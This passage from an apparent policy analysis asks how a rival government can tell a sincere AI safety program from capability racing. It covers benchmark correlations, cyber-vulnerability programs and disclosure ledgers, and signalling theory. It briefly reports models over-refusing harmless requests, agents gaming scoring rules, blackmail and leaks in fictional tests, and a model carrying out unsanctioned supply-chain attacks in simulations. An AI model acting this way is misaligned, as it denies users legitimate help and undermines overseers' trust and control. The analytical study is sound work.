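The models in the 2024 study are now old. The most capable chat models in its published sample of scores were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B. Ren and colleagues gave a reason to expect the correlations to change over time. ANLI, a set of language problems that people wrote to fool the models of its day, may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5 percent.

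Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They excluded eight benchmarks that ranked the models unreliably or hardly separated them, then compared the remaining rankings in pairs. Rankings on the ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour benchmarks were more closely related to capability rankings than to others in their own category, but more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The pattern held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after it.

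Their results for bias differ from those of 2024, when three bias tests had low correlations with capability, partly because researchers choose different tests and different scores from them. In one question from BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, John and Maria often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model picks John, but a model that reasons badly may pick him too. Accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks, and it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

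Scores on refusal tests, which measure whether a model declines harmful requests, did not simply rise with capability. But models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer can therefore easily improve a refusal score by making its model refuse more requests in general, so a rival should not take the improvement as a sign of a serious research program.

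Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked the models differently. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the 2024 data, where the tests that were only weakly related to capability were also weakly related to one another, apart from three jailbreak tests. This is a serious problem for the ratio, because one number can summarise most of what capability tests measure, but no single number does the same for safety tests.

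A third group, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), tested up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and two general-knowledge benchmarks in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. Models with higher knowledge scores completed more ordinary tasks (correlation +0.60). They did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44 across 21 models), but this correlation shrank to −0.16 when the sample was extended to 40 models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites other preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

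Small samples were misleading in Wang and colleagues' data too. Two of the safety tests had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. About a quarter of random groups of seven models produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A government that can test only the handful of models a foreign laboratory has released could easily mistake a chance correlation for a real one.

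One of their findings favours the view that safety can be separated from capability. Models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety from one developer to the next. If safety simply came with capability, the developer would make little difference. The comparison is rough because most developers contributed only a few models.

### Can alignment be separated from capability?

After GPT-4's release, some opponents of a pause in AI development argued that alignment and capability are almost inseparable. They said the main successes of alignment research had also made models more useful, including RLHF, methods in which models criticise and correct their own output, and training on text from a model that is already well behaved. They also pointed to the years before GPT-3, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study and worked mostly on theory. In the opponents' view,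 little of this work proved useful. They concluded that alignment research might not flourish while capability research was paused.

This argument combines the claim that the results of alignment research raise capability with the claim that alignment research needs capable models to work on. The second can be true without the first, since an auditor may need a powerful model to study deception but not make that model any more powerful.

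Hendrycks and Mazeika had already answered the second claim. They wrote that safety researchers can let the rest of the field advance capability and then study the resulting models. That is good advice for a university group, but it doesn't help a leading laboratory, which has nobody ahead of it to wait for.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies more convincingly that needing capable models is no reason to build the next ones quickly. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work. Fierce competition also draws people and AI labour away from safety.

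The first claim has become stronger as laboratories have automated their research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may limit capability, because people cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for automated research. If a laboratory's alignment agents found a way to stop other agents from gaming their scoring rules, the model's benchmark results might hardly change, but the laboratory could leave all its research agents unsupervised for longer and get more out of them. Neither of the two measurements Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed would be likely to detect this gain.

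Some areas of safety research do seem to separate well from capability research. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, a form of monitoring in which a system recognises inputs unlike those it has seen before. More accurate image models are usually better at it too, but some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy. This is direct evidence of safety progress without much spillover, although it comes from 2022 image classifiers, not language models.

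*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect safety and capability results to be separate. Average performance is enough to show a capability, but alignment researchers must show that nobody can make the system do certain things. If a model passes 99.9 percent of a safety test, the 0.1 percent it fails is what matters. A researcher who spends months looking for those rare failures will probably learn little that raises average performance. The low correlations for jailbreak tests fit this account.

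Verification research produces tools for checking what another party's chips or models are doing, and does not change the models. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, name it as an area that may suit cooperation between rivals.

Evaluation research is harder to separate from capability research than it seems. Testing a model does not improve it, but a good test gives other people a target for improving theirs. GPQA was made difficult in the hope of allowing realistic experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, but Wang and colleagues used it in 2026 as one of their two measures of capability. Monitoring raises a similar problem. A monitor that reliably catches misbehaving agents does not make any agent more capable, but it allows a company to run more agents.

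The two sides also disagree about what alignment includes. The opponents of a pause did not count resistance to jailbreaks as alignment, since someone can trick a loyal human assistant too. If they are right, some of the tests that separate best from capability provide little information about the problem alignment researchers most want to solve. Ren and colleagues took nearly the opposite position and defined safety research as work whose goals can be measurably separated from general capability. They advised researchers not to work on problems that larger models will solve anyway.

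That definition would suit a rival, but a sincere developer might have good reason to reject it, because people may still need scalable oversight to control very capable systems even though it did badly on the correlation test. On present evidence, the case for separating safety research from capability research is strongest for work that produces an alarm or an inspection tool, and weakest for methods that train a model to do what people want.

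### Why an average does not settle one program's purpose

Suppose researchers could measure spillover well and found that it was small on average. If 99 of 100 safety results added nothing to capability and one cut the cost of training by 10 percent, the average saving would be only 0.1 percent. But a racing developer would look for that one result and put its agents to work on it, rather than choosing projects at random.

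Measuring capability gains when the work is finished can also be too early. A careful measurement in 2018 would have shown that RLHF raised capability very little, because there were no products like ChatGPT for it to improve.

The developer can also withhold a result, because only it has the model from before and after training and can take both measurements. A racing developer would report the safety gain and withhold the capability gain. A sincere developer might do the same to protect its technical secrets. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in his own name, observes that sharing progress on safety can reveal sensitive ones. A missing capability figure is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. Carlsmith also thinks governments would find it much harder to monitor progress in algorithms than to monitor chips, because algorithms depend less on large, expensive installations.

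Even a published spillover helps some developers more than others. A method that saves 10 percent of the compute in training frees 10,000 chips for a developer that has 100,000, but only 100 chips for a developer that has 1,000. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between safety research that advances the global frontier of AI capability and safety research that helps one rival more than another. A benchmark score from a single model is not enough to distinguish these effects.

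Who benefits from a published method for saving compute also depends on whether the leader is still racing. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years if the leader stopped. While both continue, the method frees more chips for the leader than for the smaller project, but once the leader pauses, it helps the projects trying to overtake it.

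## When the claimed purpose is cyber defence

Developers also claim that some of their programs are defensive. The claim is easiest to examine in cybersecurity, where AI systems search for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use to steal data, take over a machine or crash it. If a laboratory tells a rival government that its agents look for vulnerabilities in order to fix them, the government can at least look for the fixes.

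### Where repair and attack part

Defenders and attackers both start by having a model read a program's code, or test the program while it runs, until it finds a possible flaw. Both then have to check that the flaw is real. The most convincing check is an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the software do something its makers never intended. Defensive teams therefore write exploits too, much as researchers in defensive biology may need a pathogen to develop a vaccine against it.

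Defenders and attackers act differently once they have confirmed the flaw. A defender reports it to the company that sells the software or, for open-source software, to the maintainers. The company or maintainers then write a patch, and users install it. An attacker keeps the flaw secret, because it loses its value to them as users install the patch. A flaw that the software's makers don't know about is called a zero-day.

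A single program can both report software flaws and exploit them. It might report a flaw and use it before the patch comes out, or report nine flaws and keep the tenth secret. Outsiders cannot distinguish a confirmed flaw that is waiting to be reported from one that staff have decided to keep secret.

### Who received the models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it chose not to sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.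 It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic said defenders needed a head start because other developers, some perhaps less careful, would soon have similar models.

In the announcement, Anthropic also wrote that the new cyber capabilities were another reason for the US and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", and disclosed that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. A Chinese official could believe everything Anthropic wrote about repairing software and still conclude that the program served American power.

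In June about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries joined. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security standards, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name them. A Financial Times report, cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, lists countries friendly to the US, including Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. That month the US government also suspended access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, through an export control directive. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for. Despite the restrictions, at least one group has got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors,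 Just Security reports.

OpenAI restricted certain uses of Astra rather than the whole model. On 1 September it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating under its internal rules for dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out a wide release in which the model refuses much cyber work. Only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber abilities at first, followed by defenders in a program called Daybreak Blue. The justification in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) is that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers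 do. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, for which local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register.

To reach the Critical rating, OpenAI had to do the work of an attacker. During one benchmark test, Astra found and used two zero-days, and OpenAI was reporting both to the maintainers. In a separate expert assessment, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working exploits. The announcement does not mention whether OpenAI reported those flaws too. It may well have, but a rival counting disclosures could not include them.

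### What the tests measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

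Astra's tests also covered attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 attack challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In September AISI found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs depend on) more often than previous OpenAI models did. A rival would have to worry about these results even if it were sure that OpenAI wanted to help only defenders.

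Developers didn't need a cyber program to get these abilities. AISI regards them as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Limiting Mythos to defenders therefore restricts who uses these abilities, while the capability research that produced them continues. A defensive label is a weak answer to the suspicion of racing because it describes only the customers.

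The head start may be short. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. When AISI tested models whose weights anyone can download, China's DeepSeek V4-Pro was about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In 2025 such models were 6 to 10 months behind. AISI warned that this result did not show whether downloadable models would match the more recent jump to Mythos.

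### How China read the programs

Chinese officials' private views are known only through anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg. According to a summary in OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, officials in Beijing see models such as Mythos as potential offensive weapons and question why Anthropic denies China access for normal purposes. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* reports that Amodei has called China's ruling party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments, which makes Beijing's suspicion reasonable. But Anthropic is hardly an arm of the American state, since the same article reports that the US government has banned federal agencies from using its tools and that the company is fighting the ban in court.

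Chinese analysts and journalists were less united. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions, found that few observers loudly doubted the model could do what Anthropic claimed, but they disagreed about whom the program served. A cybersecurity researcher, speaking under a pseudonym to a Chinese technology outlet, thought it made sense to let big companies check their own systems first. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic ranking its customers by payment and values and compared the business to collecting protection money.

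China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC made the most detailed complaint. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals run much of the same open-source software in which Mythos has found flaws. Members of Glasswing can find and fix these flaws early, while Chinese companies have to search on their own and stay exposed for longer. The complaint is only partly right for open-source software, because once the maintainers release a patch, a Chinese hospital can install it too. It is strongest for the weeks or months before the patch, and for Chinese commercial software, which Glasswing members have little reason to repair.

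The founder of the Chinese security company 360 had the second case in mind when he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and warned of "one-way transparency", in which American organisations could find flaws in Chinese infrastructure but China could not do the same to them. OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment*, an opinion piece by the analyst Emilio Iasiello, reports that 360 has since built its own system for finding vulnerabilities. The company claims to have found more than 3,400 flaws, of which the Chinese authorities have validated over 100. An American official would have the same trouble with these numbers that a Chinese official has with Anthropic's. The government's validation shows that those flaws are real, but not that anyone reported them to the software's makers. Iasiello argues that finding flaws faster mostly helps attackers, since defenders already struggle to fix the flaws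 they know about.

### What disclosure leaves behind

Defensive work creates records that outsiders hold. Maintainers reply to reports and release dated patches, and independent authorities issue numbered security advisories. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. A program that keeps the flaws it finds for use in attacks has no such records.

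Anthropic publishes a running count for the open-source software it scans itself. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the main May figures to a public security mailing list, so they remain available outside the company. The November figures are from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
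| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, as a share of possible flaws | 6.9% | 13.4% |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |

Most of the possible flaws had not yet had a human review. Outside security firms had examined 6,376 of them by November and confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws to maintainers. It sent the other 3,225 reports without the outside check. Up to 4,147 confirmed flaws were therefore still unreported, although some duplicated bugs that others had already found. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to write the reports. This is plausible, because some maintainers had asked it in the spring to slow down.

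Anthropic also publishes a ledger of 7,349 entries for flaws it has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a hash, a string of characters computed from a file describing the flaw. Nobody can work back from the hash to the description, and changing one letter of the description would change the hash. Once Anthropic publishes the file, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company has not rewritten the finding. Anthropic cautions that the commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. A rival can get more reliable dates by saving its own copies of the ledger.

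The dates let outsiders see when the company misses a deadline. In June, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined the early ledger. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he pointed out that ten findings were still unpublished after Anthropic's 90-day deadline and that a well-known flaw in the FreeBSD operating system was missing. The FreeBSD flaw was on the dashboard by November. Garrity also found patches older than the reports that supposedly prompted them, perhaps because the maintainers had discovered those flaws themselves. A rival should not credit a program with such patches.

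But nobody can tell from a ledger whether it is complete, because a developer can keep a flaw secret by leaving it out. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers only the flaws that Anthropic finds, in open-source software or in commercial software that it has permission to examine. Its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May, but the public has seen little beyond totals and a few examples. There is no public evidence that a partner or government agency has used Mythos to search Chinese software and kept the results, but if one had, the ledger would look the same.

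From January 2027, Anthropic plans to publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and others after 45 days, unless it has a compelling security reason not to. This shortens the time a reported flaw stays secret between Anthropic and the maintainer, but not the time before Anthropic reports it.

### What 1,000 disclosed flaws show

Suppose a program shows a rival 1,000 flaws that it has reported. If it reported a share s of the flaws it confirmed, it kept 1,000 × (1 − s) / s of them.

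| Share reported | Flaws confirmed | Flaws not reported |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,053 | 53 |
| 39% | 2,564 | 1,564 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 |

The middle row is realistic for a program that says it intends to report everything. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had reported about 530 serious flaws in open-source software, or 39 percent of the total, and had another 827 confirmed and waiting to be reported. All three rows have the same 1,000 disclosures, so that count can't distinguish between them. An attacker may need only one flaw, and even the top row leaves 53 unreported.

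A program that knows of 10,000 software flaws could also report 1,000 minor ones and lose little, so the rival should consider severity before the total. Reports of serious flaws in widely used software are better evidence, because those flaws are valuable to an attacker. But the program may still be able to exploit a reported flaw until it is patched. If maintainers patched the 1,000 flaws at the rate in Anthropic's November figures, about 124 would have a known patch, and the program would still know how to exploit most of the other 876. The true number of patches is probably higher, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

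The rival would learn more by searching the same software itself. Suppose it finds 100 serious flaws in projects that the program claims to have scanned, and the program discloses 90 of them within a year. The program either missed the other ten or kept them, so it kept at most a tenth of the flaws the rival could find. The test doesn't cover flaws that only the stronger model can find, which are the ones most worth keeping. A rival with access to Mythos could run a much better test. Either way, the rival would have to keep all 100 flaws secret for a year, which is what it suspects the program of doing.

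## How a suspicious rival should weigh the claim

Job records, benchmark scores and lists of repaired software flaws all leave a rival unsure whether a developer is sincere. Governments have long had the same problem with each other's armies, and political scientists have a theory of when a state can convince others that it means no harm. Much of that theory applies to AI research, but safety research can also improve capabilities, which makes a safety claim harder to prove and less reassuring to a rival even if proved.

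### When observers can tell defence from attack

In his 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis asked when a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. He thought it depended on two conditions. The first is whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, which Jervis measured partly by cost. If a neighbour spends a dollar on forces that could attack, a state may need to spend more or less than a dollar on defences to offset them. The second, which later writers call distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a technology's harmless use from its threatening use. Together the conditions give four situations.

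| | Observers cannot tell defence from offence | Observers can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Offence has the advantage | Doubly dangerous: what protects a state also threatens its neighbours, and striking first pays | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and neighbours get some warning |
| Defence has the advantage | States alarm each other, but all of them can be fairly safe at once | Doubly stable: states can defend themselves without threatening anyone |

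A state that builds a fortress gives its neighbours evidence that it is peaceful, because a fortress can't be used to invade them and an aggressor would have spent the money on tanks. Where observers can tell defensive arms from offensive ones, peaceful states can recognise each other by what they buy and notice when a neighbour starts buying something else. Otherwise, peaceful states and aggressors buy the same things.

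Most alignment research is hard to tell apart from capability research, as the close match between Anthropic's alignment agents and PostTrainBench's capability agents shows. Tools for inspecting other people's chips are easier to recognise as defensive.

It is harder to say whether offence has the advantage, because research doesn't seize territory. The nearest equivalent is a self-reinforcing lead. If research agents help to build better research agents, a laboratory a few months ahead could pull further away, and its rivals would lose by waiting to find out what it intended. If catching up takes few resources, they lose little by waiting. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress suggests that a lead could reinforce itself, but the falling compute needed for a given level of performance and the progress of downloadable Chinese models on cyber tasks suggest that followers can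 catch up.

### Which costs reassure

Buying a fortress instead of tanks is a costly signal, an action whose cost would deter a state with bad intentions from imitating it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. A government sinks costs when it spends money in advance that it cannot recover, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it makes a public promise that it would suffer for breaking, perhaps because voters would punish a leader who backed down. Only tying its hands changes what the government will want to do when it later has to decide whether to follow through. In Fearon's model leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

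In Fearon's analysis, governments want to look willing to fight. A developer that claims to do safety research wants to look harmless, so it has to make different sacrifices to be believed. A government that would really fight for an island values the island more than a bluffing government does, so it will give up more to be believed. But a racing developer may gain more from being believed than a sincere one, since it can use the rival's trust to get ahead, so it may be willing to give up more too. If a laboratory gave a billion dollars to a hospital to prove its good faith, a rival would learn only that the laboratory badly wanted to be trusted.

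Andrew Kydd analyzed this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and later in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In his account, a state is trustworthy if it would rather return another state's cooperation than exploit it. Each state knows its own preferences but has to guess the other's. A gesture reassures the other state if a trustworthy state would risk it and an untrustworthy state would not, because making the gesture means giving up what the untrustworthy state wants.

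Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and in December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops. A Soviet leader who still meant to threaten Western Europe would have wanted to keep these forces. The Soviet halt to nuclear tests in 1985 had impressed American officials much less, because they thought the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and so gave up little by stopping.

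How much a state needs to trust a rival before cooperating depends on what it could gain and lose. In a simplified version of Kydd's reasoning, a state gains G if both sides cooperate, and loses L if it cooperates and the other side exploits it. If t is the probability it assigns to the other side being trustworthy, cooperation is worthwhile when t × G is greater than (1 − t) × L, which is the same as t being greater than L / (G + L). The state has to be more than 75 percent sure if the loss is three times the gain, and more than 95 percent sure if it is 19 times the gain. A government that expects to be at a rival's mercy if it falls behind in AI will be closer to the second case.

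### Costly signals from AI developers

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They used Fearon's two kinds of cost and two more that the political scientist Kai Quek had described. A sender incurs instalment costs gradually in the future, while it incurs reducible costs at the start but can recover them later. The examples in the table come from the CSET report, and the last column follows from the kind of cost involved.

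| Kind of cost | Example for AI | How a racing developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | A public commitment to test models | Word the commitment so loosely that nobody can show a breach |
| Sunk cost | Building facilities for testing AI systems | Use the facilities to improve its own models |
| Instalment cost | Continued accounting for how data centres use their chips | Stop once it no longer needs the rival's trust |
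| Reducible cost | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily | Recover the money through a better product |

Tied hands also require somebody who will punish a broken promise. In a 2011 article on past crises, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to trap themselves, and that the public cares more about the policy than about whether leaders do what they said. A laboratory's customers probably care even less whether it kept a promise about its research computing.

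The CSET report compares two companies. OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's risks alongside the model in 2023, but Imbrie and colleagues thought that the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier, and the rush it set off, had overshadowed this signal. (Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report came out.) Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until competitors had released similar products. This delay is a fairly good signal by Kydd's standard, because a company set on winning the market would have wanted to be first. But it was temporary, and a rival that took it as a sign that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier would have been wrong within a few years.

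### How much a piece of evidence is worth

A rival can put numbers on this reasoning with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It starts with its initial odds that the developer is sincere rather than racing, then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is from a sincere developer than from a racing one.

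Suppose the rival starts with a 50 percent estimate that the developer is sincere, which is odds of 1 to 1. If the developer announces that its program serves safety, and sincere and racing developers would announce this equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 50 percent. If the developer instead shows evidence that 90 percent of sincere developers and 30 percent of racing ones would show, the ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 1, and the estimate rises to 75 percent. Equivalently, out of 100 sincere and 100 racing developers, 90 sincere and 30 racing ones would show the evidence, so 90 of the 120 who show it are sincere.

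Failing to show the evidence also counts against a developer. Only 10 percent of sincere developers would fail to show it, compared with 70 percent of racing ones, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of one seventh and lowers the estimated probability that the developer is sincere from 50 percent to 12.5 percent. But sincere developers also keep secrets for commercial reasons. If 60 percent of them and 80 percent of racing developers would withhold a certain document, its absence lowers the estimate only to 43 percent. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment are probably this weaker kind of evidence.

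A rival's conclusion should depend on its initial belief as well as on the evidence. Suppose a government starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the claim is true. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning it is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, raises that to only 25 percent. Reaching 75 percent takes a combined ratio of 27, or three independent pieces of such evidence. A press release and ten news stories based on it count as one piece.

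The hardest number to find is the share of racing developers that would show the same evidence, because nobody has a sample of developers known to be racing. Competing laboratories have some advantage, since their managers know what they would be willing to do to look sincere. A government has to guess, and a suspicious one will guess high. If it thinks that 80 percent of racing developers would produce the evidence, the ratio falls to about 1.1 and the estimate rises only slightly, to 53 percent.

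### What spillover does to the signal

The more racing developers must give up to imitate a safety program, the fewer will do it, and capability spillover reduces that sacrifice. The following calculation is this report's own illustration and uses hypothetical numbers.

Suppose a developer assigns an amount of compute C to safety research, and a share s of it also yields capability value. A racing developer that does the same work to win trust therefore gives up only (1 − s) × C. Let B be the value it gets from being believed, measured in the same units. That value might come from a rival not starting a program of its own in response, or from a regulator exempting the program from a limit. The research distinguishes a developer sincerely pursuing safety from a racing one only if (1 − s) × C is greater than B.

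Suppose C is 10,000 chips for a year and B is 5,000. If s = 0.2, a racing developer that pretends gives up 8,000 chips to gain 5,000, so it won't pretend, and a rival can believe a developer that sends the signal. If s = 0.8, it gives up only 2,000 and comes out 3,000 ahead, so it will send the signal too, and the rival can learn nothing from it. The break-even point is s = 0.5.

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

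- The rival can confirm that the chips really did safety research.
- Both sides know s and B.
- The developer makes one choice, and nobody learns anything afterwards.
- A sincere developer wants the results of the research for their own sake, so it would pay for the work without an audience.

The assumption that the rival can confirm the work is the hardest to satisfy. If the rival cannot, a racing developer could label capability research as safety research and give up almost nothing.

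A single value of B is also too simple, since some racing developers would gain more from trust than others. Suppose their values of B are spread evenly between zero and 10,000 chips, C is still 10,000, and 90 percent of sincere developers send the signal. The share of racing developers that imitate it then equals s, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / s.

| Spillover s | Cost of pretending | Racing developers that imitate | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 50% |
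|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8,000 chips | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 0.3 | 7,000 chips | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 5,000 chips | 50% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 2,000 chips | 80% | 1.1 | 53% |

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes a spillover of 0.2 in some scenarios, which would make the signal fairly strong. But a racing developer would choose the safety projects with the most useful by-products, so its own spillover might be 0.8 even if the average for the field were 0.2. A careful rival should therefore use the highest spillover found in the kind of work that the developer counts as safety research. A narrower definition of safety research makes the signal stronger, even if it excludes some work that sincere researchers value.

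By this measure, the shares of compute that companies have disclosed or promised for safety look modest. A racing developer that matched the 6 percent of research compute Anthropic gave to safety would lose 4.8 percent of its own research compute if s is 0.2, and 1.2 percent if s is 0.8. Even if it kept a pledge like OpenAI's in 2023, of a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, it would lose only 4 percent of that compute if s is 0.8. Persuading a rival government not to respond could easily be worth more than these losses.

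### Why a believed claim may not reassure

Even if the rival were certain that the developer was sincere, the developer's safety research would still produce capability as a by-product, and a rival state cares about capability whatever the motive behind it. The next table gives the capability research that the rival should expect from a program of 10,000 chips. In the table, a sincere developer's work yields s × 10,000 chips' worth of capability research, while a racing developer that falsely labels its work as safety research devotes all 10,000 chips to capability.

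| Rival's estimate that the developer is sincere | Expected capability research, s = 0.2 | Expected capability research, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,000 chips | 9,000 chips |
| 75% | 4,000 chips | 8,500 chips |
| 100% | 2,000 chips | 8,000 chips |

Complete trust cuts the expected threat by two thirds when spillover is low and by about a ninth when it is high. With high spillover, the rival therefore has little reason to pay to find out whether the developer is sincere.

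A developer could try to strengthen a weak signal by using more chips. For a racing developer with B at 5,000, the signal separates the types only if C exceeds 5,000 / (1 − s), which is 6,250 chips at s = 0.2 and 25,000 at s = 0.8. But a sincere developer that ran 25,000 chips at the higher spillover would also produce 20,000 chips' worth of capability research, so the rival would have good reason to be alarmed even though it was right to believe the developer.

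A sincere safety program could also change its purpose under a new chief executive or government, or because of a war. Jervis made the same point about states, whose leaders cannot bind their successors to peaceful aims.

### How Washington and Beijing read each other's safety talk

American and Chinese officials have been making these judgements in public, without formal calculations. In May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two delegations were discussing AI guardrails. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he called it "of utmost importance" for the US to keep its lead and said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead. If he is right, China's interest in safety is weak evidence of sincerity, because a China that was racing and behind would also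 want guardrails.

Many Chinese commentators apply the same argument to American companies. Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*, which summarises a New York Times report, describes a widespread view in China's technology industry and media that American warnings about a threat to humanity are "fear marketing" meant to slow down Asian competitors. According to the report, Chinese officials and experts also find it hard to believe, for reasons unrelated to competition, that software could overpower a state that can cut off a whole city's electricity.

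Zheng's (2026) commentary *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* discusses how China and the US could cooperate to prevent a loss of control over AI. Zheng finds it strange that the companies issuing warnings keep developing more powerful models, but he doesn't take this as proof that they are spreading panic on purpose. He concludes that their warnings rest on real risks, including the break-in at Hugging Face, and that the companies may also be using safety to strengthen their competitive position.

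A company's decision to keep developing models is only weak evidence that it is racing. A racing company would certainly continue, but a sincere one might well do so too if it believed that stopping alone would only hand the lead to somebody less careful, which is Anthropic's stated reason. Suppose a rival starts out thinking that a company is 50 percent likely to be sincere. If 80 percent of sincere companies and all racing ones would continue, seeing the company continue lowers that estimate to 44 percent.

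China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (12 November 2026) criticizes the US for calling for AI cooperation while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. Four days later, the US Commerce Department issued rules limiting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

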